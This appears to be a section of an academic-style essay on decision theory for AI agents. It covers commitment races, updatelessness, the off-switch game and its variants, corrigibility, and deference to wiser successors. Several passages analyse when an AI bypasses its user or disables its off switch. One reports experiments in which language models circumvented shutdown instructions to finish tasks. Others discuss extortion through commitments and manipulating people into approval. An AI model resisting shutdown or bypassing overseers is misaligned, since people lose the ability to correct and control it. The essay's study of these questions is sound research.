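In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Each most wants to dare while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will often have a reason to bind themselves irrevocably. They give in to credible threats, because resisting would have worse consequences, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. Each therefore gains by committing before the others do. Concern for reputation usually discourages people from giving in, since a child who hands over his lunch money invites more bullying, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

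If others can predict an agent, its commitments influence them as soon as they work out what it will do, which may be before it has done anything. So the agent that commits first in time doesn't always win. An agent that thinks hard about its opponents may also discover that its best response to their commitments is to yield, which gives it a motive to commit before thinking much about them. Each agent does better by committing early, while it still knows little, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first.

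In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they must divide 100 units of a resource, and the second system has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is about 67 for the first system and 33 for the second. If the first system considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky division fair and the second prefers Nash's, each will see the other's demand as bullying. They end up at war over commitments they may have made years before they met.

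Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a serious problem, but thinks AI systems may be more prone to it than people, because a system might be able to make itself vengeful for life by changing its code, which people can't do simply by deciding to. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a system could also use credible commitments to earn trust, by committing to erase private information, but commitments could enable extortion and prevent anyone from stepping in when the stakes are high.

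### Updatelessness

An agent is updateless if it follows the plan that was best according to the credences it had before it learned what it now knows. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 450 dollars. An updateless agent pays even after the coin has landed heads, when paying gains it nothing.

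A resolute agent would also pay if it had adopted that plan beforehand, while an updateless agent would pay even if it hadn't. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent that has made no commitment, realises that it would have liked to make one, and acts as if it had.

Updateless agents can still learn. In the debate over Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes learning as responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. An updateless agent with the charter could plan to study it and then make it permanent only if the results were favourable.

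Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that others know to be updateless has the same advantage as a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel, so agents in a race have a reason to become updateless as soon as they can. But an agent that becomes updateless very early ties its later choices to whatever it believed at the time.

### Chicken against a predictor

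Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it thinks of a new possibility in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Their example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees his move before making hers. Her payoff is 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

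A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole plan and responds in the way that is best for him. If she plans to swerve when he dares, he dares, and she gets −1. If she plans to dare whatever he does, he swerves, and she gets 0. Once he has dared, she would do better to swerve, but she does better overall if she is disposed to dare anyway, because he then swerves.

Now suppose that some predictors dare whatever Alice plans. Macé and his co-authors call them "crazy", though the term also covers predictors who dare by mistake, or because they wrongly expect her to swerve. In real bargaining, a more likely case is an opponent who has committed himself to some idea of fairness. If *p* is the probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's two plans are worth:

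- always dare: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*
- yield to a dare: −1

Yielding is better if *p* is above 1/10.

Below that threshold, an updateless Alice may have to crash knowingly. Suppose *p* is 0.05, so that always daring is worth −0.5. If she then sees the predictor dare, she can infer that he is crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her plan and swerved. She knows that she will crash if she dares and lose only 1 if she swerves, but following her plan means daring. A defender of updatelessness would say that normal predictors swerve because she is committed to daring even in this rare case. That argument depends entirely on *p* being right, and if it is wrong, Alice can't correct the mistake after the crash.

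### When Alice hasn't thought of crazy predictors

Suppose instead that it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She expects every predictor to swerve if she always dares, so she values that plan at 0 and adopts it. Then she sees a predictor dare, and the possibility of crazy predictors occurs to her. Macé and his co-authors describe three ways she could respond:

- *Closed-minded*: she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan.
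- *Ex ante optimal*: she works out what credence she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows whichever plan would then have been best. She can choose only among plans that fit what she has done so far.
- *Unexploitable*: she does the same, unless revising her plan would let an opponent profit from making her aware of something. In that case, she keeps to a plan that she found acceptable before the discovery.

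The last two are forms of open-minded updatelessness. In both, Alice revises her starting credences because she has thought of a new possibility, but she doesn't use the dare as evidence about the predictor in front of her. If she did, she would swerve whenever anybody dared, and every normal predictor would exploit this.

How she should set the new credence remains open. If she treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, *p* would be 0.5 and she would yield. She might do better to consider which evolutionary processes could produce opponents who like to crash, but it is hard to see how this would give her an exact figure. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because it constrains only the ratios between old credences.

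Suppose she decides that *p* should have been 0.3. The three versions then lead to these results:

| | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: dares | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Ex ante optimal: yields | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable: dares | 0 | −10 | −3 |

A normal predictor who knows that Alice is of the ex ante optimal kind can exploit her. He dares, which makes her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. She gets −1, but she would have got 0 if she had been certain to stick to her original plan. She can prevent this only by daring every time, but that plan is worth −3 by the credences she now endorses. Alice therefore can't be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable in this game if *p* is above 1/10. If *p* is lower, there is no conflict, because always daring is the best plan.

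The unexploitable and closed-minded versions give the same result here but can differ. If the agent with the charter had committed itself to Fix with no rival involved, and then thought of reinterpretation on its own, nobody would profit from its change of mind. The unexploitable version would then let it drop the charter, whereas a closed-minded agent would go ahead with it. Closed-mindedness also gives no answer in some cases, such as when the agent discovers a rule that makes its planned act impossible. The agent then needs some other way to choose, such as looking for the closest plan it can still carry out.

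Even the ex ante optimal version doesn't let an agent drop a commitment whenever it would now prefer to. For the agent that deterred a rival, let *c* be the credence it should have given to reinterpretation at the outset. Making the charter permanent is then worth

60(1 − *c*) − 400*c* = 60 − 460*c*

If the rival would have foreseen that the agent would back out on thinking of reinterpretation, and would have imposed his own charter as a result, then a plan to back out is worth −100. The agent should therefore keep its commitment if *c* is below about 0.35. With *c* at 0.2, it should go through with a permanent charter worth −32, although it could now get 0 by backing out. The rival would have imposed his charter on an agent he expected to back out, so the agent should keep its commitment even after he has gone, when doing so may seem perverse.

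That conclusion assumes that the rival predicts the agent very well. If he would have given up anyway because he believed the announcement, the plan to back out is worth 0, and the agent should drop the charter. Many actual commitments, at least between people, are probably closer to the second case.

Open-mindedness helps only while the agent still has something to decide. If it had made the charter permanent immediately, instead of committing to do so next year, every plan still available would include a permanent charter.

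### Is it a mistake to be exploitable?

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and think the unexploitable one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice believes *p* should have been 0.3, she would have to rely on credences she now considers mistaken to prefer always daring. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would still have yielded and normal predictors would still have exploited her, so her late discovery leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

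Another weakness of the unexploitable version is that it does not depend on how common exploiters are. If Alice came to think that 99 per cent of predictors were crazy, she would still have to dare. This plan would be worth −9.9, and its only advantage would be avoiding a loss of 1 against the remaining 1 per cent.

The argument for refusing to revise a commitment is that others may respond to an agent's willingness to revise it. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one critic argues that in ordinary Chicken, an agent loses value if it has any ability to revoke a commitment. The critic says that if Alice suspects she has overlooked some kinds of opponent, she should allow for this before she commits, perhaps with a catch-all. The reply is that a catch-all might make her more cautious, but it doesn't settle what she should do once she thinks of a specific new possibility. She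 would still have to judge her commitment by either her old credences or better ones.

Kokotajlo's more serious objection in the same discussion was that the race could start again. If opponents know that Alice is open-minded, they can threaten her in a way she has never thought of. She will revise her starting credences to include such threats, conclude that she should have planned to give in to them, and give in. Agents would then race to surprise one another with outlandish commitments. The reply was that open-mindedness only encourages others to make Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know about from the outset.

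That reply seems right if the proportion of opponents who always dare is fixed, but the proportion may depend on what they know about Alice. Suppose 5 per cent would always dare if she were known to be closed-minded, and 30 per cent if she were known to be open-minded, because more of them would then find it worthwhile to commit. A closed-minded Alice would get −0.5 on average and an open-minded one −1, so she would do better to be closed-minded.

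Macé and his co-authors list three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded: thinking uses up resources, further thought might give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others might treat it better if it were closed-minded. A later defender of their view, commenting on Soto's essay, argues that such cases don't count against the ex ante standard. If Alice knows that others will punish her for being open-minded, she should include this in her calculation, and may conclude that she should become closed-minded. If she knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will harm her. This answers the objection to the standard, but Alice may be unaware of the strategies that would exploit her, just as she was unaware of crazy predictors.

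Closed-mindedness has risks of its own in bargaining. DiGiovanni describes a version of Alice who worries about conflict and commits herself to accepting any offer above 20 per cent. She hasn't thought of Yudkowsky's suggested policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose that Bob proposes how to divide 100 units, and both get nothing if she refuses. If he offers her 21 and keeps 79 for himself, Yudkowsky's policy would have her accept with a probability slightly below 50/79, or about 0.63. Bob could then expect less than 50, so he would do better to offer an even split. A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment and gets 21, even if she thinks of this policy before Bob makes his offer.

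Soto doubts that very capable agents will find a way out of this problem. The more an agent's acts depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its situation, but the more others can influence it by controlling what it learns. He sees no rule, independent of the agent's beliefs, for deciding which information its acts should depend on. Agents with different starting beliefs may therefore choose incompatible plans, each of which looks best to the agent that adopts it. He also doesn't think greater intelligence will necessarily help. Getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself, and bargaining among equally capable agents may be similar, because each also gets better at looking for an advantage. His argument is a reason not to assume that the problem will go away, but it doesn't show that capable agents will often end up in conflict.

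### When the agent's standards change

An agent may also change its mind about how to reason. Macé and his co-authors wanted agents to be able to revise a commitment after discovering better principles for setting credences. Following a suggestion by Clifton, DiGiovanni goes further and would allow any refinement that a "maximally wise" version of the agent would endorse. He calls this "really open-minded updatelessness".

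His example is an AI system that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset. It defines "maximally wise" as having its current list of hypotheses, its current principles for setting credences and its current picture of what the world is made of. Later, it stops fully accepting Bayesianism, the view that rational beliefs are exact probabilities updated by conditionalization, and no longer thinks in terms of starting credences. But it is still committed to doing what a Bayesian would have wanted, so it has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism.

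Suppose the agent with the charter made such a commitment when its credence in a good charter was exactly 0.8. It later decides that its evidence supports only a range from 0.4 to 0.95. If it can't wait, its new standards give it no preference between Fix and Leave, but its commitment still requires it to choose Fix. Becoming aware of more ways charters could go wrong wouldn't release it from the commitment, because its definition of wisdom allows for new possibilities but not for new ways of representing belief.

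The agent could try to avoid this by leaving "maximally wise" undefined, but then it needs another way to tell whether a change in its standards is an improvement. One suggestion is to ask what it would think if it had all the relevant information. No real agent can find that out, so it would have to decide which information matters most. Well-informed people also disagree about which philosophical views are confused. Ten years with constitutional lawyers might lead the agent to regard its old faith in permanent rules as naive, while ten years with officials who benefit from the charter might lead it to regard its old doubts as naive. In either case, it could consider its own change of mind progress and attribute the alternative to manipulation.

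If the agent picks one of these selves by its present standards, it relies on the standards it wanted to leave open to revision. If it defers to whatever it comes to believe, anyone who can influence its reflection can change its commitments, much as a normal predictor can exploit Alice by making her aware of something. DiGiovanni asks what minimal definition of wisdom would be good enough to lock in, and how an agent could tell, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

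Abram Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) supports open-mindedness for a different reason. Demski argues that ordinary updateless agents may fail to learn things we would want them to learn, including what is valuable. Suppose an AI system has equal credence that only rainbows are valuable and that only puppies are. It will find out which is true before it fills its universe with one or the other. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The best plan seems to be making whichever turns out to be valuable.

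But each hypothesis might also assign value to what happens in the possible world where the other is true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". If they care about the other world as much as their own, the plans have these expected values:

| Plan | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each cares equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
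| Make whatever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the updateless system still makes rainbows after learning that only puppies are valuable, for the sake of a possibility it now knows to be false. Demski concludes that an agent still working out which starting credences to trust should be able to revise them.

One critic found it hard to see how a nosy neighbour hypothesis could make sense. Demski answered that it is at least mathematically coherent, and that an agent that starts with a very wide range of hypotheses will have many nonsensical ones that it can't easily rule out without learning. Another critic pointed out that strange hypotheses can mislead ordinary agents too. For example, an agent might never eat apples because it thinks a god will reward it for this after death. On this critic's view, the agent needs better starting credences. Demski thinks the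 problem is harder for updateless agents, because evidence can lower an ordinary agent's credence in such a god, while an updateless agent always decides using the credence it started with.

Some people would therefore distinguish between observations and calculations. The agent would keep to its original credences about what it observes, but would always use the results of its own reasoning. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto objects that philosophers have found no sharp distinction between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might still gain by committing before they finish calculating. The distinction is hard to draw even in Alice's case, because when she sees a predictor dare, she makes an observation and also thinks of an explanation that she could, in principle, have thought of before the game began.

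## Does it help to leave the decision to people or to wiser successors?

An agent that doubts its own standards could let someone else decide. In the charter example, the agent could ask the people who will live under the charter to approve it, or leave the choice to successors, human or artificial, who will have had longer to think. Those people can answer now, but they may misunderstand the charter or be wrong about what they want. Successors may understand much more, but the agent can't easily tell whether their judgement will be better or just different.

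### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences but which is uncertain what they are. The robot moves first. It can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Carrying out the plan gives the person utility U, and switching off gives 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

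Neth explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks U is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10, the average of that range. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

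Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that if the person is rational, meaning that she approves the plan exactly when U is at least 0, asking is never worse than the robot's other options. If the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative, asking is strictly better, by

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}

where E is an expected value. The first term is the advantage of asking over switching off, and the second is its advantage over going ahead. For the hotel they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. The proof closely resembles that of Good's theorem on free information, because Alice's answer tells Rob whether U is positive.

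The result holds only if Alice's answer depends on U. If a faulty switch turned Rob off half the time, whatever Alice wanted, waiting would be worth only 5, and Rob would do better to book at once. A robot that regards human intervention as a random fault therefore has no reason to keep its off switch working.

For asking to help, the robot must also be uncertain about U. If Rob thinks that U lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking adds only 0.5. If Rob is certain of U, asking adds nothing, and any chance that Alice will decide wrongly makes asking worse than acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

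### When people give misleading answers

Neth argues that the theorem doesn't guarantee deference from realistic AI systems, partly because it relies on the same assumptions as Good's theorem. So even if Alice always answers truthfully, agents might not defer if they give special weight to the worst cases, have imprecise credences or doubt that they will update correctly.

Neth's other reason is that Alice's answers may mislead. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Let ε be the probability that her answer is the opposite of what she really wants. When Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so he should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. In the original example, where Rob is much less sure, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and the threshold is about 31 per cent.

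Good's theorem still holds in these cases, since Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer. But in the off-switch game, asking Alice also gives her the decision, so Rob can't book the hotel if she refuses. If Rob could overrule her, and ε were 2 per cent, it would be willing to hear her answer but would book the hotel whatever she said.

The charter has the same structure if people are equally likely to misjudge a good charter and a bad one, with probability ε. If the agent's credence that the charter is good is *p*, asking people is worth 100(*p* − ε) and fixing the charter at once is worth 200*p* − 100. Asking is better only if ε is below 1 − *p*, i.e. if people are less likely to be wrong than the agent thinks it would be in fixing the charter.

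| Agent's credence that the charter is good | How often people judge it wrongly | Fix at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | 60 | 80 |
| 0.8 | One time in ten | 60 | 70 |
| 0.8 | Three times in ten | 60 | 50 |
| 0.99 | One time in ten | 98 | 89 |

The last row is the most worrying, because an agent's confidence may be a mistake. If it wrongly has a credence of 0.99, it will ignore people who would have stopped it nine times in ten. Neth accepts that ignoring fallible people can be reasonable for an agent that began with sensible credences. But the off-switch game appealed to designers because it seemed to remove the need to specify human values correctly, which they find very hard. If the robot defers only when its starting credences are right, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

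Neth argues that we have little reason to expect failures to defer to be rare, because people often misreport their preferences, and that even one failure may do lasting harm when the act is irreversible. In another of Russell's examples, an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it will go ahead without asking them.

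The case for deference also depends on whether the agent can get the same information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors did, that an agent with another source may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the charter example, if a free study would reveal whether the charter is good, the agent would have no reason to let people decide as well, because in the theorem their decision matters only for the information it carries. An agent that thought people had a right to choose their own laws would have a reason to ask them even if it learned nothing.

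Developers might instead train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown would plausibly make deference a stable trait. Deference might still fail in situations unlike those in training, probably including a decision to make a charter permanent.

### When people can't rank the options

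Later work has varied the model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use a more specific model, in which the robot learns a person's utilities from her stated preferences. She may make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. They reach these results:

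| | Robot is certain of her utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Asking ties with the best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Asking is never optimal | It depends on the figures |

The top row supports deference, but only to someone who never makes mistakes. If the person can make mistakes, a robot must be uncertain about her utilities to defer to her, but that uncertainty isn't always enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a longer paper by the same three authors, tests this in 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot learns from 30 error-prone choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, whereas robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

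They also consider what happens if asking takes up the person's time. A robot that is certain of her utilities will then never ask, even if she makes no mistakes. An uncertain robot will ask only if the expected gain outweighs the inconvenience to her. Rob's gain from asking was 8 in the first hotel example and 0.5 in the second, so in the second a very minor inconvenience to Alice would stop it from asking.

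Their most distinctive result concerns people with incomplete preferences. In the earlier example of the liberty and prosperity charters, a voter might think liberty deserves between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight. If pressed for a single figure, she may say 55 per cent today, which makes the liberty charter worth 73 and the prosperity charter 67. Tomorrow she may say 45 per cent and choose the prosperity charter. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat one of these answers as a mistake. If it is also certain which charter she really prefers, it will act without asking her.

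Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers commonly train language models on choices of this kind, by showing people two answers and making them pick one. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the options. The robot can then learn several utility functions for one person. If that person is rational, asking them is again never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better according to all of those functions.

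This supports deference less than it may seem to. Suppose the robot proposes a charter that the voter can't rank against the present arrangements. If it asks her, she keeps the present arrangements, and if it acts alone, she gets the charter. Neither outcome is better on every utility function, so a rule like maximality permits the robot to impose the charter. The protection against an irreversible act comes from Benavoli and his co-authors' assumption that an undecided robot takes no action, not from the theorem.

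They also reply to Neth that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty, that their model already allows for human error, and that people have no incentive to lie to an assistant that maximises their utility. The last claim is plausible for one person with one assistant, but a faction that would benefit from a charter has an obvious reason to exaggerate its merits. They accept that deception may arise among many people and AI systems, and that it is an open question how an AI system should keep updating its beliefs. The bottom right cell of their table also matches Neth's main conclusion, that an uncertain agent may or may not defer to fallible people.

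### What the agent knows and people don't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, drop this assumption. In their main example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code designed for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

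| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which version its code is for. Her best response is to approve if she has version 2.0 and refuse otherwise, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They can do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. She then knows that any request is about code for 2.0 and approves it only if she has that version, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses her half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

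Giving people more information doesn't always lead an assistant to defer to them more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask her. If she can see the whole number, it should ask about only one of its two kinds of code. The extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.33, but she gets to decide less often. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send a short message can reduce how often it defers.

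One of their results does favour deference. If the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, always asking is an optimal policy. The agent with the charter could try to meet this condition by explaining its evidence in full. That may be impossible if the evidence took years to gather and the people have a month to vote.

Since the assistant and the person share the same payoff in this model, bypassing her is by definition good for her. Garber and his co-authors reply that a payoff function may leave out some things she cares about, perhaps including having a say. They also assume that asking is free and happens only once, and they don't know how often real situations resemble their examples. Their results are best read as counterexamples to the idea that better-informed people always get more control, and don't predict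 how often an AI system will bypass anyone.

### Putting obedience first

An agent might defer even when it disagrees, if it valued obedience enough. The simplest design adds a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task the agent finishes is worth 30. It will shut down if it has three tasks left, which are worth only 90, but resist if it has four, which are worth 120. A larger bonus only raises the number of remaining tasks at which the agent resists, and that number has no limit.

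Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank outcomes lexically. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers its tasks only to break ties. Thornley's proposal instead uses gaps in the agent's preferences between different shutdown times. If no option is certain to comply, the lexical design lets tiny differences in risk override everything else, as the lexical version of the precautionary principle does. Benavoli and colleagues see this problem with a rule like "do not kill", which might stop a robot from ever driving a car, but they think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid it.

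Actual systems don't reliably follow such an order of priority. Benavoli and his co-authors describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions meant to take precedence over a user's requests.

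Obeying a shutdown instruction would also be of limited use with a permanent charter, because the agent could put the charter in place before anyone told it to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recalls a broader standard that Nate Soares and his co-authors set in 2015, under which a "corrigible" agent tolerates correction, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Making a charter permanent might violate the last condition even if nobody had forbidden it. Misleading people into approving a charter would violate the condition on manipulation, though their approval would count as a success in the off-switch game.

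### Passing the decision to successors

The agent could also leave the question of the charter to later AI systems. The plan would be to make AI systems wiser before they do anything irreversible, and then let them work out what to do. In 2025, DiGiovanni argued that this plan is less safe than it sounds, even if the AI systems involved are well-intentioned and extremely capable. The argument has four premises:

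- *Relevance*: our views on some concepts affect what we count as a catastrophic mistake. They include views on when credences should be imprecise, how to allow for unawareness and which decision theory is correct.
- *No clear check*: nobody can clearly verify which views on these concepts are correct. DiGiovanni calls concepts that meet both conditions "wisdom concepts".
- *Inheritance*: the attitudes of the first AI systems that people defer to will eventually shape the decisions of their successors.
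- *Weak evidence*: if an AI system is capable and hasn't tried to seize power, this doesn't show that it has the attitudes to wisdom concepts that we would endorse on reflection.

If all four are true, people who hand over every question about wisdom concepts may be passing on bad answers without knowing it. DiGiovanni concludes that people should think through some of these concepts beforehand, at least in outline. The argument doesn't rule out deferring to AI systems, and it leaves open how much of this thinking people should do themselves.

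The charter illustrates the first two premises. Suppose three successors have the same evidence, which supports any credence from 0.4 to 0.95 that the charter is good, and that they can't wait:

| Successor's standards | Choice | Options it considers mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| A best guess of 0.8 and expected utility | Fix | Leave, which gives up 60 |
| The whole range and maxmin | Leave | Fix, which may be worth −20 |
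| The whole range and maximality | Fix or Leave | None |

Later events won't settle their disagreement. If they fix the charter and it turns out to be bad, the first successor can say that it always gave this outcome a one-in-five chance.

The relevance premise is weaker when some option is acceptable by every standard. If these successors could wait at a loss of 10, the first two would choose to, and the third could also wait without going against its preferences. Their disagreement matters mainly when they have no such option, or when their standards differ so much that they can't agree on which option is safe.

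### Can nobody check?

A defender of deference might say that later AI systems can earn our trust through their record. DiGiovanni imagines two copies of an aligned AI system deciding whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes, which they can never contact. One copy assigns a probability of 0.213 to these beings making decisions as it does, and says its principles for reaching such figures have worked well in the past and in complex simulations. The other answers that principles don't "work", because they are the standards by which we judge what works.

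That reply goes too far for some principles. If one method of forecasting elections is right much more often than another, that counts in its favour by almost anybody's standards. But its record doesn't show how well it works for questions that nobody will ever see answered. Arguments about sure losses are another partial check. They rule out some ways of choosing, but the dispute between Gustafsson and Thornley showed that what else they rule out depends on premises that careful people reject.

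The two copies next consider asking further copies of themselves to reflect, then realise that they are the ones people already asked. They turn to their developers' old views, which they intend to idealise, but they don't know what "idealise" means here either. DiGiovanni admits that the story is a caricature, but it shows why more intelligence may not be enough. The copies lack an agreed standard for a good answer, and they don't get one by reflecting further.

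Another reply is that a truly aligned AI system would have the right attitudes by definition, or would at least want to find out what we would think on reflection. DiGiovanni accepts that this might be so but points out that we can't observe alignment in this full sense. We observe that a system is helpful and does well on problems with checkable answers. We don't yet know how far this carries over to problems whose answers can't be checked, so the premise about weak evidence seems right, at least for now.

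### Would careful reasoners converge?

If all careful reasoners would eventually agree, it might not matter much which attitudes the first AI systems had. But shared evidence makes reasoners converge only if they largely agree on what it shows, and disagreements about wisdom concepts are partly about that. Suppose that one successor starts with odds of 4:1 that the charter is good and another with odds of 1:4. If both think that each of five independent findings doubles the odds, they end up at 128:1 and 8:1, or credences of about 0.99 and 0.89, and both favour Fix over Leave. If the second successor instead thinks the findings are worthless, its credence stays at 0.2 and it still chooses Leave.

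Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, consider whether the wisdom of AI systems would resemble ours. They think it might, because AI systems also have limited computing power, benefit from simple rules of thumb for the same reasons people do, and may come to take part in human institutions. But it might also differ sharply, because human thinking evolved partly to save scarce mental effort, and an AI system with more computing power might rationally put much more effort into a problem. These arguments are about methods of reasoning, and two agents using the same methods could still disagree about, for example, whether to judge a permanent charter by its worst case.

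Agreement is also weak evidence if the reasoners aren't independent. Suppose there is a correct answer and each of five successors has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If they reason independently, a majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always give the same answer, they will be right only 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent but each has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, a majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time. AI systems that learn from their predecessors may be closer to copies than to independent judges, so when they agree, people may mistake an inherited assumption for a conclusion that each system reached independently.

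Wiser successors might still come to agree about credences and decision rules. Human philosophers' continuing disagreement doesn't rule this out, because they have had limited time and ability. But people who defer to their successors need some reason to expect them to converge on the right answer, and the successors' agreement alone wouldn't provide one.

### A long period of reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once it was safe from immediate catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The case for it resembles the case for Wait. Even centuries of reflection would be short compared with how long a permanent charter might last, and people could correct early mistakes during that time.

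As with asking people, the value of reflection depends on ε, the chance of a wrong verdict. If the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10, reflection is better than fixing the charter at once only if ε is below 10 per cent. But the agent has no good way to estimate ε, because it would have to know which verdicts were right, and it is reflecting to find that out.

Time alone might not lower ε either. DiGiovanni warns that competition could lead people to adopt philosophical views for reasons other than their merit. For example, if groups that are willing to act quickly gain power over those that hesitate, the views still held after a century of debate may be the ones that permit quick action. Who takes part may also depend on early accidents. DiGiovanni raises these points against the suggestion to defer to a large population of human minds running on computers instead of to AI systems,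 and they apply equally to a long reflection by ordinary people.

A reflection also needs rules about who may speak, what counts as manipulation and when to stop. The people who write those rules have to take a position on some wisdom concepts before the reflection begins. Reflection therefore can't replace all the earlier thinking that DiGiovanni calls for, though it can still help, because they could start with rules that allow for their own revision.

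### Should people try to make AI systems wise?

Johnson and colleagues argue that they should. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, including problems in which values conflict, the possible outcomes can't be listed, or the choice may change what the chooser wants. These are close to the three failures of standard decision theory that this subject began with. Some of the strategies are rules of thumb. Others are for deciding when to use which rule, and include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeking other points of view and adapting to the context. Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are especially weak at the second kind.

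They would rather give AI systems good ways of reasoning than the "right" values, because treating today's values as correct could stall moral progress. This is attractive for an agent that may fix a charter, since the charter could make the same mistake permanent. But the choice of strategies isn't neutral either. One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, where an AI system refrains from any act that risks harm according to even one of several conflicting norms. Imposing permanent rules will be wrong under some norms, and leaving people without the protection of a good charter will be wrong under others. If inaction counts as an act, the strategy may rule out every option, and if it doesn't, the strategy favours Leave.

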